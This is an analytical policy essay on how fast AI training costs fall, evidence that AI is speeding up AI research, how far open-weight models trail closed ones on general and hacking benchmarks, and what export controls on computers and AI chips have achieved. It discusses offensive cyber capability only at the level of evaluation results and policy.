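"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" assumes that a fraction θ of each year's random change in a technology's cost carries over into the next year. When θ is 0, its formula for forecast errors reduces to the simpler one, which treats yearly changes as independent. The paper tested values of θ on 53 technologies by making more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, starting from every possible past date and using only the five most recent yearly changes. A θ of 0.63 matched the size of the errors well, while a θ of 0 predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. For a five-year forecast based on fifty yearly changes, using 0.63 instead of 0 raises the expected squared error from 5.5 to about 9.5 times the variance of the yearly changes.

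Their estimates for four technologies give the five-year forecasts below. Each technology's cost should end up within the range in the last column about two times in three.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Central forecast after five years | Likely range after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.0- to 2.6-fold |
| Transistors | 1.6-fold | 12-fold | 6- to 26-fold |
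| DRAM, a type of computer memory | 1.6-fold | 9-fold | 3- to 31-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 2.3-fold | 67-fold | 4- to 1,200-fold |

DNA sequencing got cheaper faster than anything else in the data, and its forecast range is very wide. Across the sample, technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year. Farmer and Lafond don't know why, but the pattern suggests that AI, whose costs have fallen even faster, will be hard to forecast precisely.

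The study is more reassuring about whether trends last. The method worked even though some technologies' trends changed suddenly, and the measured errors include those changes. Forecasts also improved when Farmer and Lafond used a longer history, which would not happen if old data soon became irrelevant. But they kept only technologies whose costs had clearly fallen and dropped 13 others, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They also found some evidence that costs fell more slowly than the method predicted when forecasting more than about 11 years ahead.

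### When a $100 million model costs $100,000

The table is based on a training run that costs $100 million today and an assumed 1.3-fold yearly growth in computation per dollar. It compares the results for slow, medium and fast estimates of how quickly algorithms improve.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Combined yearly fall in cost | Cost after five years | Years until the cost is $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
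| 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | $7.3 million | 13 |
| 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | $160,000 | 5.3 |
| 6-fold | 7.8-fold | $3,500 | 3.4 |

Depending on how fast the cost falls, after five years the run might be affordable only for a well-funded company, or it might cost less than a used car. The starting price matters far less than the rate of decline. If the run cost $1 billion today, the wait would be 1.8 years longer at the middle rate.

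This spread exists because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have already improved, and for whom, not because of possible future shocks. More data will therefore narrow it only if researchers first agree on what to measure. The random-walk formula assumes that the history is known, so this disagreement adds uncertainty beyond the formula's error bars.

### AI that speeds up AI research

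A long record is useful for projection only if the process that produced it continues. Until recently, the number of human researchers and the computing available to them limited how fast algorithms improved. If AI systems now do much of that research, projecting the old rate forward could underestimate future progress.

The best evidence of such a break comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration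 to AI assistance.

The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4-fold if models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that capability jumped once, when Anthropic released Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He says one could argue for that possibility from the public models alone.

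In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons that capability depends on algorithms multiplied by training compute. If the growth of training compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the pace of overall progress. Researchers also need computing for experiments, so their own work must have sped up even more. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so a plausible two- to three-fold speed-up in algorithms implies a four- to nine-fold speed-up in labour. Cotra raises her guess to about ten-fold because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a 12-fold speed-up, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

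In the cost example, algorithms that improved 2.8-fold a year would improve about 13-fold a year if they advanced 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. The wait for a $100,000 training run would shrink from 5.3 years to 2.4, but only for people who could use the new methods. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Faster research inside one company may therefore extend that company's lead at first more than it lowers costs for others.

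One year is also a very short record. In the random-walk formula, the variance of the forecast error five years ahead is 30 times the variance of yearly changes if the trend is estimated from one yearly change, and 5.5 times if it is estimated from fifty. A forecaster who extends Anthropic's latest pace to 2031 is therefore relying on almost no history. Ignoring that pace, however, means assuming that the old process still holds.

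### How much of the acceleration is compute

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out growth in the compute used for training, but a company also uses compute to test ideas. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

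software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If that share applies to the 80% that METR credits to AI, AI's own share falls to 44% (55% of 80%), which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

Part of this dispute is about how to divide credit between AI and compute, since the company may have bought the extra compute because AI was useful. The division still matters for forecasts, because a company that has the chips can easily copy an AI researcher, while experiments need chips that somebody has to manufacture, power and pay for. The more the acceleration depends on experiments, the sooner a shortage of compute could end it. Tadepalli also thinks his result favours rules that restrict R&D compute.

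Money may limit how long the trends can continue. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If its spending kept quadrupling each year, it would rise from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion in two years and more than $2.5 trillion in three, so growth will almost certainly slow before then.

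*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models what a slowdown would do to algorithms. If A is the quality of algorithms and E the compute spent on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. For algorithms to keep improving at a steady percentage rate, E has to keep growing. In the long run, the logarithmic growth rate of A is λ/β times that of E, so halving E's rate halves A's. If fourfold yearly growth in experiments sustains a 2.8-fold gain in algorithms, twofold growth eventually sustains only about 1.7-fold. At that rate, the cost of the $100 million training run takes 8.9 years to fall to $100,000 instead of 5.3. Algorithmic progress would slow gradually, as the shortfall in experiments accumulates.

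This model leaves out research labour, partly for simplicity. If it were true, AI researchers could not speed up progress at all, which is hard to reconcile with METR's assessment. Greenblatt's equation seems more realistic, and it implies that a chip shortage would slow the acceleration without necessarily cancelling it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so a slowdown caused by chip supply is more plausible for the end of the decade than for 2027.

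### How well people have forecast AI

Human forecasters can, in principle, take such breaks into account. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and expecting their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have worked well.

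| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

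Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He blames a break in the trend for part of why he forecast progress that was too slow. Capabilities had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. Extending the faster trend would have been more accurate, even though a longer history usually improves forecasts for the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the change to the arrival of reasoning models. One of its four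 measures showed no acceleration, possibly because that test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks that developers have recently trained models on.

Eighteen months of underestimates are evidence that people adjust too slowly when AI speeds up, but they are weaker evidence about the next decade. One burst of progress probably caused many of the misses, so they are not independent, and most concern what the best models can do, not what an old capability costs. Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that his own revenue forecast may prove too high. Scharre's cost projections were too high because frontier models needed less compute than he expected. Planners should probably give more weight to fast scenarios than superforecasters did in 2025, but still prepare for a slowdown.

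### Futility needs a minimum speed, not a steady one

People who think access controls are futile often describe the fall in cost as predictable, and critics reply that nobody can forecast technology that well. But the argument doesn't need a predictable rate. It needs the cost to fall fast enough to defeat the control in the period that matters. If the cost has to fall by a factor K within T years, the average yearly fall must be at least:

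K^(1/T)

For the cost to fall a thousandfold, from $100 million to $100,000, it must drop by an average of tenfold a year over three years, fourfold a year over five, or twofold a year over ten. If it stalls for two years and then falls fast enough to make up the difference, the control still fails by the projected date. Evidence that the rate is erratic is therefore not enough to establish that controls will last.

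The random-walk formula can turn this into rough probabilities. The table assumes a ten-year record, Farmer and Lafond's value of θ, and the yearly noise that one of their fitted curves implies for a technology improving this fast.

| Past yearly gain from algorithms | Chance the run costs under $100,000 in 3 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Under 1% | Under 1% | 20% |
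| 2.8-fold | 4% | 42% | 93% |
| 6-fold | 37% | 85% | 99% |

These figures are only illustrative, because AI is improving faster than any technology in the data used to fit the curve. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a straight line, which implies more noise and changes the middle row to 13%, 45% and 83%. More noise makes an early failure more likely and a late failure less certain.

The argument that controls will eventually become futile is fairly strong over ten years at the middle and fast rates, and it doesn't depend on smooth progress. It is much weaker over three years, and at the slowest rate it probably doesn't hold even over ten. A claim that controls "must soon fail" therefore needs evidence for a particular rate and a particular group of actors, since small developers working alone may face the slowest rate.

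Predictable progress would help people who want controls. If regulators knew that a capability would become affordable to small groups in about five years, they could decide when to tighten a compute threshold, when to stop relying on it and when hospitals or power companies must have better defences. Erratic progress is harder to govern because a control might fail before anyone has prepared. Farmer and Lafond similarly argue that good plans need the probabilities of different outcomes, and that single-number forecasts can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large.

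Regulators can reduce some of that uncertainty by measuring what drives the trend instead of waiting to see it in prices. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, how much of a developer's research spending goes to capital such as chips. Anthropic has published a first snapshot of how much of its research AI carries out, and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. If such figures jumped, a government could bring its preparations forward before a cheaper model appears on the market.

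## How long new capabilities stay with a few developers

How much warning a government gets also depends on how soon other developers match the leaders and publish their models. Several groups now measure this by comparing open-weight models with closed ones. In 2025 and 2026, the best open-weight models usually did about as well on tests as closed models released two to eight months earlier. Someone training a model alone on a small budget would have had to wait years to match those closed models.

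### Lags of two to eight months

The usual way to measure how far an open-weight model is behind is to count the days between its release and that of the first closed model that scored at least as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026. In November 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

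Averages over many models fall within the same range. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI reported in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. At that lag, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models can. Mozilla promotes open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

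In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results on 70 short tasks, the hardest of which normally call for ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's earlier tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

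In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same model's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had put another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills.

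| Source | Open-weight model | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 2 months |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General capability | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
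| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why the measures disagree

The choice of model explains only part of the variation in estimated lags, because a single model's lag can differ from test to test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's general tests. On AISI's long simulated attack, it did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and because a model may get stuck for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to plan over many steps.

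Easy tests also hide differences between models. The scores in this table are percentages from CAISI's assessment.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School contest mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
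| Building attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |

Nearly every model gets close to full marks on the first two tests, so those tests show almost no lag. PortBench is harder, and CAISI has never published it, so developers cannot train on its questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Tuning to public tests probably explains some of that difference, but not all of it, because GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public.

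A small difference in an open model's score can also change its estimated lag by months, because the best closed models improve in jumps. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147, and GPT-5, released that August, scored 150. An open-weight model released in late January 2026 would therefore be nine months behind if it scored 147, but less than six months behind if it scored 150. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.5, which was released that month, is 145 to 155, which includes both scores.

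The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it. After 29 days it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than the lag on an average day.

Projections of the lag are even less reliable. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on Artificial Analysis' main index and found that it would reach zero around 3 December. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. Raschka's measurement of 93 days is from 3 December, though he used a different index from the same company. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If these rates continued, the gap would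 close in about 11 months. But leading developers tend to pull ahead in bursts, so a line fitted while others are catching up will miss the next burst.

### Models that nobody outside can use

All these lags are counted from the day a developer announces a closed model or puts it on sale, but the developer has the capability before then. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true diffusion lag therefore also includes the time the developer kept the model private.

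For example, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Counting from the announcement rather than the release would have roughly doubled a typical lag, and OpenAI must have had some version of the model even earlier. The released version may have been better than the announced one, though, so the extra four months may not apply to all of o3's abilities.

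Those hidden months are much less useful for preparation than the others, because they lengthen the adaptation buffer only if the developer tells somebody what the model can do. They do help the developer, which can use the model for research before its rivals have anything similar.

### What an individual can run at home

The best open-weight models are too big for a home computer. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K2.6 would barely fit on sixteen of them. People who want to run a model privately on their own machine have to use a smaller one.

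In 2025, Epoch AI found that a single consumer graphics card priced below $2,500 could run models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. A Qwen model from July 2025, which uses only part of its 30 billion parameters at a time, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored less than eight months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

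Newer evidence suggests that the gap is still substantial. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September 2026 was three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis' index. The best model that fits on one server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single GPU was 23 behind. Because the index doesn't measure the gap in months, we can't tell from these figures whether the lag for home users has changed since 2025. Raffel mentions reports that models running on home computers are approaching the best closed models of late 2025, which would put the lag at a year or less.

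Instead of running a model at home, many people can rent a server for a few hours or pay one of the many companies that host open-weight models. The longer lag before a model can run at home matters mainly to someone who wants to avoid leaving records with a supplier.

### Cheap training, publication and copying

The lags mostly apply to downloading published weights, one of the four routes to a capability. The waits for the other three are very different. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a useful example because Epoch AI has estimated its training compute.

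| Route to roughly GPT-5's level | Wait | What mainly decides the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access | None | OpenAI's decision to sell |
| Download weights | Just under 6 months | Moonshot's ability to catch up, and its decision to publish |
| Train a model alone for $10,000 | About 5 to 8 more years | How fast costs fall |
| Steal the weights | Unknown | OpenAI's security |

The second row refers to Kimi K2.5, which scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150. Its training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost about $4.3 million at the H100 rental price of October 2026. The cost has to fall 430-fold to reach $10,000, which takes 4.7 years at the historical rate of 3.6-fold a year and 7.6 years at the slower rate for people who rely on public methods and data. Because Moonshot published the model, individuals got access to it years before they could have afforded to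 train one like it.

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls only about 1.5-fold in four months at the historical rate, and about twofold at a faster rate of 7.8-fold a year. A company that relied on this alone to match the leader after four months would need at least half of what the leader spent. Moonshot seems to have used far less. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11 times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, though it labels the estimate speculative. Even if better methods cut the compute needed tenfold a year, an 11-fold saving should take just over a year, but Moonshot managed it in less than six months.

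Some of the difference may come from an error in the estimate for GPT-5, or from Kimi K2.5 doing better on tests than in real work. Moonshot's methods may also have been more efficient than OpenAI's from the beginning. In any case, ordinary progress in chips and algorithms is too slow to explain how Moonshot caught up so quickly with so much less compute.

Cheap training helps explain why a company like Z.ai can compete at all. According to CAISI, Z.ai earned only $105 million in revenue in 2025. It can easily afford a final training run that costs a few million dollars, while one as large as GPT-5's would cost about $49 million at the same rental price. Z.ai can also raise money from investors. Its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July.

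How long a capability stays with a few developers depends partly on what they choose to publish. OpenAI's open-weight model gives the clearest evidence. In August 2025, two days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below o3-mini, a closed model OpenAI had released six months earlier. OpenAI had better models and chose not to publish them, so neither cost nor skill explains that gap. Similarly, Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but only sells access to Qwen 3.6 Plus.

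Raschka's comparison gives a rough idea of what would happen if Chinese companies stopped publishing models. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the closed frontier and the best American one about six, so without the Chinese models the lag would have been about twice as long. Two days earlier, before Amazon published Ergo, it would have been longer still. This estimate holds only if Amazon would have built the same model without Chinese work to learn from, which may not be true.

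The public therefore gets new capabilities within months not only because costs fall, but also because a few well-funded companies catch up and some of them give their models away. If they all stopped doing so, the wait for individuals could grow from months to years even if chips and algorithms kept improving at the same pace. Cheaper training makes such restraint harder, though, because more companies would have to agree to it.

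Rivals can catch up by working out the leader's methods, as SemiAnalysis describes, or by distilling its models. Outsiders have trouble telling how much each contributes, since a company that distils a rival's model has little reason to announce it.

Distillation can work quickly when a developer has full access to the teacher. In Epoch AI's data on small models, Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a Qwen model of the same size, trained on R1's outputs, that scored 62%. But DeepSeek owned the teacher, so this is weak evidence of how well distillation works for a rival who has to collect answers through a paid service.

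The spread of hacking skills doesn't settle how much distillation matters either. Few outsiders could query Anthropic's Mythos Preview after April 2026, yet Z.ai published a model with comparable skills in August. Z.ai may not have needed to distil, or it may have distilled other models, such as OpenAI's similarly strong GPT-5.5, which went on sale in April, or the newer Anthropic models that followed in June. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company said the new skills emerged during post-training, the stage when both distillation and reinforcement learning usually happen.

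There is therefore strong evidence that publication helps capabilities spread, but the evidence on distillation is mostly circumstantial. A policy that stopped rivals from collecting a closed model's answers would achieve little if they mostly rediscover the methods themselves.

### What the head start was worth in cybersecurity

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. The company gave the model only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

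The defenders were not the only ones with such capabilities, because GPT-5.5 went on sale the same month. AISI counts the gains in hacking ability from GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest it has seen. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at building attacks but slightly better at a set of hacking puzzles. OpenAI still controlled who could use GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models took a few months to get close to Mythos Preview. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found in a joint test that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after holding them back for two weeks to finish safety checks. It reported that the model scored 54% on ExploitBench, close to Mythos Preview's 57% and up from the 21% that CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. Different groups ran these tests, so the scores are only roughly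 comparable. By then, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 had reached 78%.

Other tests support a more modest view of GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was still Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3 came without meaningful safeguards and significantly adds to what malicious actors can do. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its restrictions are worthwhile, but CAISI had also assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

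So restricted release gave defenders about four months before anyone could download something similar. How much they gained depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws were fixed and how many users installed the fixes, neither of which can be inferred from the number of flaws found.

Publishing a security fix can also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use the published fixes for a popular web browser to work out how to attack it before users received the update, for about $1,000 of computing. Finding a flaw early therefore gains a defender little if the fix takes weeks to reach users, and when AI discovers many flaws, attackers have more fixes to study.

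Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the rise to freely available software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, used with either cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that private security companies are tracking the same trend.

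The rise in attacks began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the NCSC did not attribute the attacks to any one model, and resold access to closed models does not depend on published weights. The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and that their tools gave them no abilities a typical attacker would lack without them. Many of these attacks probably did not need a model as good as Mythos Preview, so keeping such models from the public for longer might not have prevented them.

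Falling running costs probably mattered more here than any new skill. In AISI's long simulated attack, a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but at that price an attacker looking for any poorly defended target can afford to fail often. Ready-made attack software also removes some of the work of putting a model to use, which ordinary businesses find difficult. In a developer survey for Mozilla, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than weaker models.

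If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers might have used it against flaws that defenders instead found first, and the rise might have begun in spring. Or most of the damage might have been the same, because so many organisations had left old weaknesses open. The events fit both accounts. Counting how many of the discovered flaws attackers later tried to exploit would help to decide between them.

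On 1 December 2026, the NCSC warned of a further jump in capability in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If the developers' head start again lasts four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a comparable model between April and July 2027. The NCSC wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, which would also leave attackers less time to learn from each published fix.

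## What controls on computing have achieved

Installing software fixes faster makes better use of a developer's head start, while controls on computing are supposed to lengthen it, or at least help governments learn who has one. The United States restricted exports of fast computers in the 1990s, long before modern AI, and has restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022. The European Union, California and New York now use training compute to decide which AI models need extra safety work. Each of these rules set a numerical threshold, and computing got cheaper afterwards.

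### Fast computers in the 1990s

The US government required a licence to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Fast machines can help to design nuclear weapons and break codes, according to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress. But officials had not worked out how fast a computer a particular country would need for uses other than nuclear weapons.

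The Clinton administration relied on Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study of which computers it was possible to control, when it revised the limit in 1995. A small, cheap machine that dealers sell by the thousand is hard to keep from a determined buyer, especially if the buyer can add processors later. A useful limit must be above the speed of such machines but below the speed that important military work requires. This range shrinks over time because the uncontrollable machines keep getting faster while the computing needed for an old weapons calculation stays the same.

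Goodman and his co-authors thought machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control, and expected that threshold to rise to about 7,000 by 1997. GAO summarized them as saying that controls below that level would become "increasingly ineffectual" and would damage the credibility of export controls in general. The administration chose a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in the countries of concern and kept a limit of 2,000 for military ones, but soon had to raise both.

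| Date announced | Limit for civilian buyers, in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Before September 1993 | 195 |
| September 1993 | 2,000 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in a little over eight years, and 27-fold in the last two and a half. Chips improved much more slowly than that, and the bigger change was that ordinary processors could work together. The 2002 limit was set to allow servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, so each processor contributed about 6,000 MTOPS, close to the 1995 limit for a whole computer.

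Buyers could also link separate machines. In theory, 28 computers just under the 1995 limit add up to more than 190,000 MTOPS, and none of them would have needed an export licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it covered single machines and could not stop anyone from clustering them. In January 2001, according to a news story reposted by LinuxSecurity, the White House acknowledged that the United States could do little to stop other countries from building powerful systems out of networked computers.

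How much a cluster helps depends on the work. If a fraction p of a job can be split among N machines and the rest has to run on one, the job gets faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

On a cluster of 32 machines, a job that is 99.9% divisible runs 31 times as fast as on one, but a job that is 95% divisible runs only about 12.5 times as fast. Trying keys to break a code is the first kind of job. Many physical simulations are closer to the second, because each part needs results from its neighbours. This difference may explain why the State Department thought clustering had made fast computers uncontrollable, while the Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine.

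The government also gave up some control before it had to. It justified the 190,000 limit by predicting that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available in early 2002. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO checked with the ten companies that were supposed to make them and found that only Unisys did. The prediction had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit and told officials that foreign competitors would otherwise take the market. GAO added that countries of concern had found it difficult to build their own machines with performance between the old and new limits.

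Export controls did not permanently deny other countries computers, but they were still delaying access to some extent when the US government abandoned that approach. Conditions on use worked poorly because the United States could not monitor what many of the exported computers were being used for in countries such as China. A buyer's promise to use a machine for weather forecasting therefore gave little assurance.

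Congress was still considering what to do about these controls in January 2006, when Fergusson (2006) briefed it in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. That April the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counts 64-bit operations and multiplies them by 0.9 for specialised vector processors and by 0.3 for ordinary ones. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. In effect, the government stopped trying to control computing in general and concentrated on the machines that were hardest to imitate with common parts.

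### AI chips for China

AI chips are a more promising target for controls than the computers of the 1990s, because so few companies can make them. The first US rule, in October 2022, also addressed clustering by restricting chips that combined high speed with the fast connections that let thousands of them work on one training run. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, and sold it legally in China. DeepSeek trained its inexpensive V3 model on 2,048 of them. A year after the first rule, the government dropped the connection test and restricted the H800 too.

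Chinese companies can also own or rent chips in other countries. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of licensing requirements from the last days of the Biden administration. This created doubt about which rules still applied. Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether Chinese AI companies used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to get Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said in guidance of 31 May 2026 that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed, but it did not tell legitimate data centres to stop operating.

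Smuggling is another route, and its scale is very uncertain. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been H100s in one cluster, they could have trained GPT-5 in less than a week. But the smugglers' customers are scattered, and they also need the chips every day to run models and test ideas.

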